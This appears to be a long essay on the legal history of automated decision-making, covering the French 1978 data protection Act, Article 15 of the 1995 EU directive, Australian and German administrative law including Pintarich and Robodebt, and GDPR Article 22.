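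Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A 1986 newspaper headline about two patients at one treatment centre blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong apart from patients' reports of pain, and the story became public only after months of inquiries. Perhaps operators are more likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong and didn't fix it, and when the press reports the event at once.

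The warehouse manager could easily end up in this position. Suppose the company sends him 60 flags every Friday and gives him an hour to review them. If comparing one file with the leave records takes fifteen minutes, he can check only four properly. A reservation rule would make him the decision maker in all 60 cases, although the company decided how much time he had. Buchanan asked in 1976 how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and a legislature would also have to ask about the manager's time.

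### Companies don't have minds either

Holding the company accountable avoids some of this unfairness, because the company bought the software and set the manager's timetable. It also casts doubt on the first line of the IBM page. A company has no mind and can't feel shame, yet people can sue it and courts can fine it, so a computer's lack of a mind doesn't by itself rule out legal accountability. The law made companies accountable by treating them as persons with their own property, and it could in principle do the same for a computer.

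Suppose a legislature did this for the attendance software, and required the employer to put $100,000 in an account in the software's name. The dismissed woman could sue the software and collect $30,000. That would compensate her, but the loss wouldn't affect the software, which has no use for money. Somebody would still have to change how it counted leave, and the employer would have a reason to do so only if it had to refill the account. If the law didn't require that, the account would protect the employer. If 40 workers were in the same position, the account would pay three in full and a fourth in part, and the rest would get nothing.

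Suing an ordinary company works better because a company acts through people. After a large fine, its directors may lose their bonuses or jobs, and they have the authority to order a change. This is one reason it matters whether directors must be human, as some company laws require.

Legal accountability may not be enough. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that computers' decisions are a problem because they differ in kind from people's, even if they are morally no worse. On this view, a computer that has never felt pain can't grasp the full weight of a moral reason, whereas someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged them. If this is right, compensation from the company can't replace a decision by a person who understood what dismissal would mean. However, many decisions by large organisations would fail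 the same standard. When a worker loses her job after three committees have each approved part of a restructuring plan, there may be no one who made the decision and understood what it would mean for her.

### What the law does with "must not" and "cannot"

In law, "must not" usually imposes a duty, while "cannot" marks the limit of a power. A person who breaches a duty has done something wrong and may be liable for it, but the act can still take effect. For example, a courier may be fined for speeding, but the parcel still counts as delivered. A person who acts without the necessary power may have done nothing wrong, but the act has no legal effect. In many countries, a will without witnesses transfers nothing, though writing one is not an offence.

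Suppose the warehouse's software dismisses the woman, who earned $700 a week, without anyone's approval, and a court hears the case 20 weeks later. If the law forbids employers to let a computer dismiss a worker and sets a fine of $5,000, the employer pays the state, and she remains dismissed, with no compensation unless the law also provides for it. If the law instead provides that a dismissal has no effect unless a human decided on it, her employment never ended, and the employer probably owes her 20 × $700 = $14,000 in wages.

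Statutes often don't separate "must not" from "cannot" so neatly. A legislature can both punish whoever broke the duty and make the decision void, or it can give the worker a right to compensation. A law stating that a human being "must" take a decision may impose a duty or set a condition for the decision to be valid, and a court may have to work out which was meant. Courts have also had to rule on whether a computer's output is an official decision at all.

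The wording about power helps the worker less than it seems to. Her employer will treat the dismissal as valid until a court rules otherwise, so she goes without wages until then. If the employer loses in court, it can ask a manager to read the file and dismiss her again. If the manager does so lawfully, she receives some back pay but still loses her job.

Denying a computer the power to decide can also harm people it has treated well. If a benefits office's computer has no power to refuse a claim, it may have no power to grant one either, and thousands of people could discover that their benefits had never been validly awarded. The legislature could prevent this by limiting the rule to unfavourable decisions. A duty is easier to adjust, since the fine can depend on the harm. An inspector can also enforce it when no worker complains.

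A rule that rests on what computers can't do well needs regular revision as they improve. Moor's example of an ability they lacked was the quick grasp of context that lets people understand a pun, and language models have made that a poor basis for a rule. Better computers don't weaken a limit on legal power, because even a perfect program would have no authority until somebody gave it some. But the limit could do more harm as computers improve. If software made half as many wrongful dismissals as managers did, some workers would wrongly lose their jobs because a rule kept the decision with managers. A legislature could then defend the rule only with a reason that didn't depend on accuracy, such as Weizenbaum's objection to the bases of a computer's decisions.

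Accountability may become harder to secure as machines improve. Matthias expected designers to lose control as their machines learned more for themselves. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation and lose skills as automation increases. If the same happens in offices, a manager who approves the recommendations of very good software will become less likely to notice when one is wrong.

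## 1978 to 1995: France bans decisions based only on a computer profile

While Weizenbaum and Moor were debating what computers should decide, the French parliament had to settle the question by law. SAFARI, a government project to give each person a single identification number across all public files, prompted the law. Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté* describes a March 1974 headline in *Le Monde* that played on the project's name by referring to hunting the French. The prime minister stopped departments from linking any more files without his permission. In November the president gave a commission six months to propose safeguards.

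The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found little actual harm from computers. For instance, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet keep their files on computers. The commission worried more about the future, especially about the saying that computers don't make mistakes. A computer could receive false data or follow biased reasoning, and it would not notice if the result was odd. People would still treat the result as authoritative, and whoever had used the computer would usually benefit from encouraging them to.

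The commission did not object to computers that prepared decisions, or that made decisions which had to be automatic anyway. It thought payroll files were mostly harmless because they applied precise rules to objective facts. Payroll is a good example of Simon's programmed decisions. But the commission thought that relying entirely on a computer to judge human situations would be a *démission*, a French word for resigning that also means giving up one's responsibilities.

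The commission also expected power to shift towards the specialists who built computer models. The official in charge usually couldn't analyse how a model worked, so could challenge it only with common sense.

### From the bill to the Act

Under the government's bill of 9 August 1976, no court or administrative decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct could be based only on automated processing. Parliament extended this rule to private companies and made it stricter for courts, according to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020).

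A 1977 Senate report, which Djeffal summarises, gives some of the reasons for the ban. The drafters disliked what they had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", and they expected a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone had to interpret the law. They also conceded that human decisions could be wrong.

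That concession means the drafters' case did not depend on computers judging worse than people. An official who blames a decision on a printout avoids responsibility even if the printout is right. But the drafters were predicting a danger, and had no French system of this kind to examine.

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the version that the upper house adopted on 17 November, already contained the separate rule for courts. The two houses then disagreed over the bill as a whole. On 21 December the Sénat rejected one version, printed as its *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), and the same day adopted the final text in a new reading. This text became the Act of 6 January 1978.

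The Act also created a 17-member supervisory authority, the CNIL. According to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980), the authority started work on 5 December 1978, and the whole Act was in force from 1 January 1980.

### What Article 2 covered

Article 2 of *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), in the French Ministry of Justice's English translation, did not allow a governmental or private decision involving an appraisal of human conduct to rest *solely* on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Court decisions involving such an appraisal could not rest on that processing at all.

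If a computer gave a man a high score for the risk that he will reoffend, a judge who gave him a longer sentence based on the score and the testimony of two witnesses would break the rule for courts. An official could refuse him a permit on the same evidence, because the score would not be the only basis for the decision.

The phrase "appraisal of human conduct" left out a lot of official work, such as calculating a pension from someone's years of contributions. It did cover deciding whether an unemployed man had really looked for work.

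The new reference to a profile narrowed the article further, since the 1976 bill had covered automated processing of any kind. The Act defined personal data and automatic processing but not "profile", so it was unclear how much a computer had to infer about someone before the article applied. The warehouse's count of missed shifts may not be a profile, in which case the Act would not cover the dismissal. The bill would not have covered it either, because the warehouse is a private firm. The Act would much more clearly cover a program that combined absences, lateness and complaints into a reliability score.

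Read literally, the article concerned what a decision was based on, not who made it. A manager who spent an hour considering only a personality score would still have based the decision solely on that score. Later readers of the European version mostly asked how much a person had contributed to the decision, which is a different test.

Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing when the results were used against them. This right applied even if the decision also had other bases, or the computer's output did not describe a profile. The dismissed woman could have used it to find out that the software ignored protected leave, even if the manager had spent a long time on her file.

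The 1975 Commission Informatique et libertés had seen that such a right would be useless if nobody kept the records. It wanted organisations to preserve both the data and the steps of the processing, at least where the consequences for people were appreciable. Computer specialists objected that programs were numerous and constantly changing. The commission accepted this difficulty but held that organisations still had to archive the reasoning.

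The Act provided little means of enforcing Article 2. It set prison terms for offences such as processing personal data without declaring it, but none of its criminal provisions mentioned Article 2. The article also didn't specify whether a decision that broke it was void. Someone who lost a job or a benefit through such a decision would have had to find a remedy elsewhere in French law.

### The European Commission takes up the idea

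For more than a decade, France was almost the only country with such a ban. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, the first international treaty on the subject, had no rule on automated decisions. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) lists only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992 as passing similar provisions before the European Union did.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive on data protection, which each member state would have to implement through its own laws. One clause came almost word for word from the French Act but omitted the stricter rule for courts. The wording changed several times before 1995.

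| Text | Decisions covered | Forbidden basis | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions appraising conduct | Automated processing alone | None |
| French Act, 1978: courts | Court decisions appraising conduct | A computer profile, even with other grounds | None |
| French Act, 1978: others | Administrative and private decisions appraising conduct | A computer profile alone | None |
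| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions assessing conduct | A computer profile alone | None |
| Amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect a person | A computer-made personality profile alone | Contracts; decisions authorised by law |
| Directive 95/46/EC, 1995 | Decisions with legal or other significant effects | Automated evaluation of personal aspects alone | Contracts; decisions authorised by law |

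The French rule prohibited decisions based only on a computer profile. From 1990 the drafts instead gave each person a right not to be subject to such a decision, which left it unclear whether the decision was unlawful if nobody objected.

The European Parliament wanted an exception for people who had asked for the assessment or consented to it. It also wanted people to be able to challenge the information and arguments behind a result that harmed them, much as Article 3 of the French Act allowed. The Commission rejected the exception for consent. Governments in the Council reportedly disagreed about whether the rule should exist at all.

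### The Commission's two arguments

The Commission gave a different justification with each draft. In 1990 it was concerned that people would lose the ability to influence a powerful institution's decisions about them if the institution relied only on their "data shadow", meaning the image of them in its files.

In 1992 the European Commission wrote that the result produced by a machine has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The French commission had raised the same concern, which it called *démission*. The European Commission added expert systems as an example.

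The two arguments call for different remedies. Letting people put their case before a decision is made would largely address the concern about the data shadow, but an official could still listen and then follow the computer. To prevent abdication, the official has to examine the computer's result and be willing to reject it.

The argument about abdication also fits the wording of the rule badly. It concerns a person who defers to a machine, but the rule covered only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a program refuses a loan by itself, no official is involved who could abdicate. The danger the Commission described is greatest when an official decides with advice from software, which the rule still allowed. Only the French provision on courts dealt with that danger directly, by keeping the profile out of the judge's reasons altogether.

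The Commission tried to close the gap by explaining that the rule prohibited the strict application of a system's results, and that "human judgement must have its place". An employer could not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological evaluation, or rank applicants solely by a personality test, even if a person then chose from the list. On this reading, a decision still counted as solely automated if a person approved it without exercising judgement.

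The Commission offered no evidence that officials were deferring to computers. It wrote only that the misuse of data processing "may become a major problem in future", which Djeffal takes as an admission that it was not yet a major problem. Experimenters have since tested whether people defer to computers.

### The conditions of Article 15

The final rule became Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted on 24 October 1995. It applied only if a case met four conditions, which Bygrave examined one by one:

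1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision has legal effects for that person or significantly affects them.
3. It rests solely on automated processing of data.
4. The processing is intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

An organisation couldn't avoid the article just by calling a decision "advice". Bygrave thought that the output counted as a decision if whoever produced it was likely to act on it. He also thought that a program's response could count even if no person was involved at that moment. A decision could have a significant effect without changing anything, so an employer who tested several applicants and hired none could still have significantly affected each of them. The Commission thought that a commercial brochure did not affect anyone significantly.

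The word "solely" was harder to interpret. Read strictly, it would exclude every decision, since people write every program. Bygrave therefore took it to mean that no person had actively exercised real influence over the outcome. A decision issued in a manager's name would still be solely automated if nobody had assessed the computer's result before it became final. The ten-second click would probably not count as assessing the result, but this would be hard to prove because the employer controls the evidence of what the manager considered.

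The Commission gave the example of a cash machine that refuses a customer who is over her credit limit, which it did not count as evaluating her personality. According to Bygrave, a program does evaluate her personality if it refuses her because of an analysis of how she has paid her debts. He also saw solid grounds for applying the rule to a pension decision based only on income and assets, but according to an official Norwegian report, the rule did not cover such a decision.

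The attendance software is another borderline case. Like the cash machine, it compares a number with a limit, but the number is a record of conduct, and the article explicitly mentioned conduct and reliability.

### The exceptions

Even a case that met all four conditions could fall under an exception. An organisation could use a solely automated decision when entering into or carrying out a contract, if it gave the person what they had asked for. If it refused, it needed suitable measures to protect their interests, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it included safeguards.

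The Commission had explained in 1992 that a bank, for example, could grant loans on the computer's score alone. If the score was too low, the bank might put off its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

But a favourable decision can still be a bad one. Bygrave imagined a customer who is satisfied with the loan a program offers her, although the program did not take into account facts about her life that would have qualified her for a bigger loan on better terms. She has no protection because she got what she asked for, and she may never learn that she could have had a better loan.

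The warehouse could probably also have used the exception for contracts, if dismissing someone counts as part of carrying out an employment contract. It would then have had to let the worker put her point of view. On Bygrave's reading, that had to happen before the final decision, and the people responsible had to take her view into account. She could have told them about her protected leave, so the exception, properly applied, would have helped her more than a manager who read the flag and agreed with it.

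The directive also gave people a right to learn the logic behind such decisions. Bygrave inferred that organisations would have to understand and document their own programs to answer requests. The preamble protected trade secrets but did not let organisations withhold all information.

### A ban in Belgium, a right in Norway, both in Italy

The directive required each state to "grant the right", and states interpreted this differently. Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. Norway, which is not a member of the Union, gave people a right they had to exercise, so a decision could go ahead if nobody objected.

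*The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter that compares Article 15 with its successor, describes how Italy's 2003 data protection code combined a ban with a right to object. Article 14 of the code barred courts and administrative bodies from assessing a person's conduct solely by automated processing that defined a profile or personality. If a private company did so, the person had only a qualified right to object.

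The difference could be large. Suppose an Italian benefits office and an Italian bank each refuse 1,000 people because of the same computer profile, and 30 people in each group complain. An inspector could act on all 1,000 of the office's decisions, which are unlawful, while the bank has to answer at most 30 objections and its other 970 refusals stand.

One reason to treat the two differently is that a citizen can't take a claim for benefits to a competing office, while someone turned down by one bank can try another. That argument is weaker if the banks all buy their scores from the same company, and it hardly applies to a dismissed worker, who has only one employer to object to.

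Ireland was the only European country to add an exception for people who had consented. France rewrote its rule in 2004 to bring it closer to the directive. According to a report for the Assemblée nationale, the French bill's changes included relaxing the rule for favourable decisions.

### Why people seldom relied on it

*The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* cites one judgment on the scope of a national version of the right, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice issued in 2014, nearly twenty years after the directive. The judgment dealt with the question only briefly. That single example suggests that the right rarely decided a case, though people may also have used it in disputes that ended without a reported judgment.

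The German case, which concerned the credit scores of a company called SCHUFA, shows one reason. The court held that the rule did not cover the scoring because a person made the final decision on credit and the computer only prepared the evidence. The rule would have applied if the lender had decided on the score alone. Any lender that had an employee make the final decision therefore had a good defence, and a customer would find it difficult to show that the employee had considered nothing but the score.

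Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it did not apply unless all four conditions were met. In 2000 he also thought that such fully automated decisions were still far from widespread. Companies that used them could often rely on the exception for contracts, and public bodies could often rely on a law that authorised the practice. Courts could find little help with the ambiguous words in either the directive or its drafting papers.

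People also had little to gain by objecting. As Bygrave read the article, a successful objection could make the organisation critically review the criteria behind its decision, but the organisation did not have to change them or add others. A refused borrower might go to the trouble of proving that the bank had broken the rule, only for a person to refuse the loan again.

European regulators also gave the principle little weight abroad. Their joint working party classed it as an additional principle for certain kinds of processing, and the "safe harbor" agreement of 2000 on sending personal data to the United States left it out. Bygrave argued that the principle should instead be a core part of data protection everywhere.

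A code of practice published in 1997 by the International Labour Office, the secretariat of the United Nations agency for work, came closer to what the warehouse worker needed. One of its principles is that decisions about a worker should not be based solely on automated processing of that worker's personal data. This principle does not mention profiles, so it would cover a decision based on a plain count of absences. Another principle is that data from electronic monitoring should not be the only factor in judging performance. But the code was guidance, so employers could ignore it without breaking the law.

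France had also not settled what a person had to contribute to a decision. In September 2014 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, published a study of digital technology and fundamental rights. The study recommended that, to make the ban effective, the law should confirm that human intervention in a decision must be real and not merely formal. A written question in the Assemblée nationale drew the government's attention to this recommendation. In 2014 the ban was 36 years old, and the European Union was negotiating Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which would replace Article 15.

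## 1998 to 2018: can a computer take an official decision?

The French ban and Article 15 limited what a decision could be based on, and presupposed that somebody had made one. In public law, whether anybody has made a decision is a separate question. A company can let software choose whom to dismiss unless a law forbids it, but an official can do only what the law empowers them to do. If a statute empowers a minister to refuse a benefit, only the minister or a lawful delegate can refuse it.

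Ministers and heads of agencies can't handle every case themselves, so they delegate their powers. In Australia, for example, the Commissioner of Taxation has delegated to deputy commissioners the power to cancel interest on unpaid tax, and authorised staff in local offices use it in a deputy commissioner's name. An officer who decides a case has used the power even if a computer types the letter, but if the computer works out the answer and nobody looks at it, it is hard to say who has used the power. The barristers' magazine Counsel warns that a British department whose automated systems lack human oversight may have delegated its authority unlawfully.

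The department may also have *fettered its discretion*, which means tying itself to a fixed policy when the law requires it to consider each case on its merits. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that an Australian parliamentary committee had the same worry about programs "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The Australian statute allows interest to be cancelled where special circumstances make that fair and reasonable. A program that rejected every request to cancel more than $75,000 of interest would do so without checking for special circumstances.

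### Britain and Australia: the computer decides for the minister

A legislature can settle whether a computer may take an official decision by passing a law that allows it. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, does this for social security and war pensions. An officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority may make any decision that falls to the Secretary of State, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A contractor's computer may also make a decision that the contractor could have made itself.

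The officer is responsible for operating the computer, which is different from deciding claims. If the computer refuses 3,000 claims overnight, she can satisfy the subsection without opening any of them. The subsection covers "any decision", including those that need judgement. But it deals only with who or what may decide, so a department could still break the law, as Counsel's warning implies, by using the computer in a way that fetters its own discretion.

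Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make any decision that the minister may or must make under the migration law. The Act treats these decisions as the minister's own. Parliament inserted the section in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the government had for relying on a program in SkillSelect, a system for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. The government replied that section 495A covers sending invitations because it is one of the minister's powers, according to Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012).

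Other Australian statutes have similar clauses. Under the *National Health Act 1953*, a computer program can use the minister's power to take administrative action, even though the department's secretary controls the program.

The Australian clauses are attribution rules, so they don't require anyone to look at an application before it is refused. In practice, the immigration department is more cautious than the Act requires. It told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that computers have helped to assess applications for more than 20 years, including in decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always makes any decision to refuse. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from errors, since a wrongly refused student loses more than the state usually loses by admitting one who doesn't quite qualify. But the department could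 change the practice without asking parliament.

### Germany: no full automation where the official has a choice

German law lets computers make some official decisions but reserves others for people. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act came into force on 1 January 2017 as part of a law to modernise tax procedure, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Its single sentence, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows automatic systems to issue an official decision entirely by themselves if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

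*Discretion* here means a choice about what to do once the facts are settled. If a law provides that a city "may" act against the owner of an unsafe building, the city can order repairs, close the building or wait. A *margin of assessment* is room to judge whether a legal condition is met, in matters that courts mostly leave to the authority, such as the mark for an oral examination. Fee notices normally involve neither. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* accordingly lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

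The German boundary resembles Herbert Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions, but it depends on whether the statute leaves the official a choice, not on what programs can do. A legislature can therefore move the boundary by replacing "may" with "must" in the statute, which removes that choice.

The boundary has a drawback, which is that officials must handle even easy cases. Suppose a city may waive parking fines and, under its guidelines, always does so for doctors on emergency calls. A computer could apply that guideline, but because the law gives the city discretion, an official has to handle the doctor's case. This requirement exists because the next driver may have an excuse that nobody thought of when writing the guidelines.

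Even when an official has no discretion, a decision can be wrong about the facts. Suppose a mother claims a benefit for a child who lives with her, and explains in her letter that the population register still lists him at his father's address. Section 35a would allow full automation because whether the child lives with her is a question of fact, but a program that checks only the register will refuse her claim. A text printed by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, includes a rule for such cases alongside the state's version of section 35a. An authority that uses automatic systems must consider facts a person has supplied if they are relevant to the individual case and the automatic procedure would miss them. This duty would also have covered the warehouse worker's protected leave, if her employer had been a public authority and she had mentioned the leave in time.

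Tax and social security have their own rules. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that authorities in these fields may choose to fully automate a decision unless something about the individual case is a reason for an official to handle it. She also reports that most German states have copied section 35a.

Austria is stricter than Germany. An explanatory document from the Austrian Parliament describes a general requirement that a human approve an authority's decisions, though a draft law would allow full automation. New Zealand has moved towards more automation. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister responsible for a new welfare law promised to automate only decisions that are "straightforward and do not require discretion". This is close to the German test, but a minister's promise is easier to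 change than a statutory condition.

### Pintarich and the unread letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a tax law that gave the commissioner the power to cancel interest. Nobody in the case relied on a clause that would have made a computer's output the commissioner's decision, so the judges had to work out what counted as a decision.

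Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to both men in early December.

They remembered the main conversation differently. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

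Celantano typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The system generated a letter dated 8 December, which was sent from another location without him reading it. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and said this "payout figure" included an estimated amount of interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

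The bank lent Pintarich the money because of the letter, and he paid the full sum on the day it was due. As he read the letter, he had settled the whole account and the office had cancelled $317,672.29, the difference between the $1,156,787.72 on his account and the $839,115.43 he paid. In February Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request about interest. In May the office refused most of the request, and in August it wrote that the December letter had been "issued in error". A year after the first refusal, it agreed to cancel part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

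Pintarich went to court over that last decision. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, in December 2014, and could not use it again. The first judge disagreed, because nobody had considered the request by then. Pintarich appealed to a court of three judges.

All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, only that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay.

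Celantano's authority did not matter to this result. He believed that an internal policy prevented him from cancelling more than $75,000, but in law he could have cancelled the whole amount. His mistake did not harm the office's case, because it helped to show that he had not made up his mind.

The majority took its test from a 1999 case in which a refugee tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff before a late submission arrived. Everyone agreed that the member had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was over whether he could still change it. In another case, a council had received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. A court held that the council had refused one application by granting the other, even without consciously deciding to. The majority distinguished that case because it concerned a right to have a decision reviewed,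 and accepted that its own test might not fit every legal question about decisions.

Justice Kerr, in dissent, thought that whether an official has made a decision should depend on how the official's act looks from outside. Celantano was doing his ordinary job, had authority over the matter and caused a letter to go out that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates one letter, gets a different one back from the typist and signs it unread. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not count as a decision, because anyone could see that he had no power to issue it.

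Kerr also warned that the majority's description of decision-making was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only when someone asked for a review. The majority thought a case like Pintarich's was unlikely to happen often, but Kerr doubted this.

The majority's test favours the government in such disputes, because only the officer knows what he had concluded and the recipient has only the letter. The judges answered that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a conclusion, but the agency also holds most of that evidence. Kerr's approach could instead hurt the government, which might have to honour every letter if faulty software told 50,000 people that they owed nothing. Australian law reduces that risk by sometimes letting an agency treat a seriously flawed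 decision as no decision at all and make it again. The tax office chose not to make this argument against Pintarich.

By the same test, if no officer had considered a benefit claim and no statute adopted the computer's result, the computer's refusal would presumably not be a decision either, even though the claimant would still not receive the benefit.

The ruling left Pintarich owing most of the interest. The office had put the outstanding amount at $361,222.47 in August 2015. It later cancelled a part that Kerr called "a very minor component", but the judgment does not give the figure. Pintarich also had to pay the office's legal costs. He might have done better by arguing that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the judges refused to let him add these arguments on appeal because he had not raised them at trial.

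### Robodebt

Pintarich lost the benefit of a computer-generated letter. Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government launched in 2015, sent people on welfare letters demanding money that many of them did not owe. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people.

The error came from *income averaging*, spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, half the year, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13 and correctly reports no income. Her annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

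A program that relies on the average will calculate that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight in which she reported no earnings. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, she seems to have been entitled to only $600 − $400 = $200 for each of those fortnights. The program shows an overpayment of 13 × $400 = $5,200, though she received exactly what she was due. She could disprove the debt with her old payslips, if she had kept them. The method would work for someone with the same wage all year, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have usually had a change in income.

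A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023. It found that the scheme's heavy reliance on automated income averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

An attribution rule would not have made these debts lawful. A clause like section 495A lets a computer use a power that an official has, and no official had the power to raise a debt from an average that did not match what the person had earned. The German test would not have helped much either. Working out an overpayment is arithmetic and involves no discretion or margin of assessment, so section 35a would allow a computer to do it once a law permitted the automation. Legislators considering such a law might have asked about the method or assumed it was sound.

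Attributing a decision to a government at least lets people know whom to challenge, but that is of limited use to someone who believes the letter is correct. The Royal Commission's report also came eight years after the scheme began. Nor does attribution settle which official must explain the choice of method. If the government pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, including the people it wrongly pursued.

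### Australian law by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear ways to seek review and plain explanations on departmental websites. By November 2026 the government had not passed one. Tin Tức reports that the Attorney-General's Department was still preparing a framework after a public consultation that ended in January 2025, and had not said when a draft would appear.

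The recommendation on websites did not need a new law. According to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, it asked agencies to publish that they use automated decisions and how the process works. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM reports that only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published guidelines or policies. One of the agencies that did not disclose this had announced that it did not use artificial intelligence without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. A fee calculator needn't involve artificial intelligence, so the announcement could be accurate, but someone who read it would probably not expect fees to be calculated automatically.

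Meanwhile the government has introduced new systems. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool for aged care, mandatory since November 2025, that sets the level of support an old person can receive. A trained assessor visits and collects the information, but the tool classifies the person and the assessor cannot override the result, so the classification is solely automated. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given less support. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement, but as of July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

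By contrast, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) would, according to iTnews, let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. It would therefore supply by statute the state of mind that the majority in Pintarich could not find in Celantano's letter. It would also allow full automation in exactly the cases that section 35a reserves for German officials. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that people's most basic rights were at stake and that automated decisions would be harder to review. The NDIS (2026) announced in August that parliament had passed the scheme's new laws, though this clause may have been changed.

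In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill much closer to the German approach. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, and require them to assess risks. Agencies would also have to tell people that a computer had decided their case, explain the grounds and let them ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in early November.

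## 2016 to 2026: Article 22 of the GDPR in the courts and under revision

Laws like section 495A of Australia's Migration Act determine whether a computer may exercise a minister's power. In the European Union, a department or company that lets a computer make decisions about people must also comply with data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It carried over the rule on automated decisions from the 1995 directive, but it binds organisations directly, so the rule could no longer be a ban in Belgium and a right to object in Norway.

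The rule is now Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The French Act of 1978 had no penalty for breaking its version of the rule.

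### The conditions and the exceptions

Dismissing the warehouse worker clearly has a legal effect, because it ends her contract. Refusing a loan is a less obvious case, since nobody has a legal right to borrow, but the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision Article 22 covers. It also lists online recruitment in which no person takes part.

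The directive also required that the processing be intended to evaluate personal aspects such as conduct. Article 22 mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing, so, read literally, it covers the warehouse's count of missed shifts whether or not that count is profiling.

Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions under which an organisation may use a solely automated decision. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by European or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 is therefore a sole-reliance ban that also gives people a right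 to review of many of the decisions it exempts.

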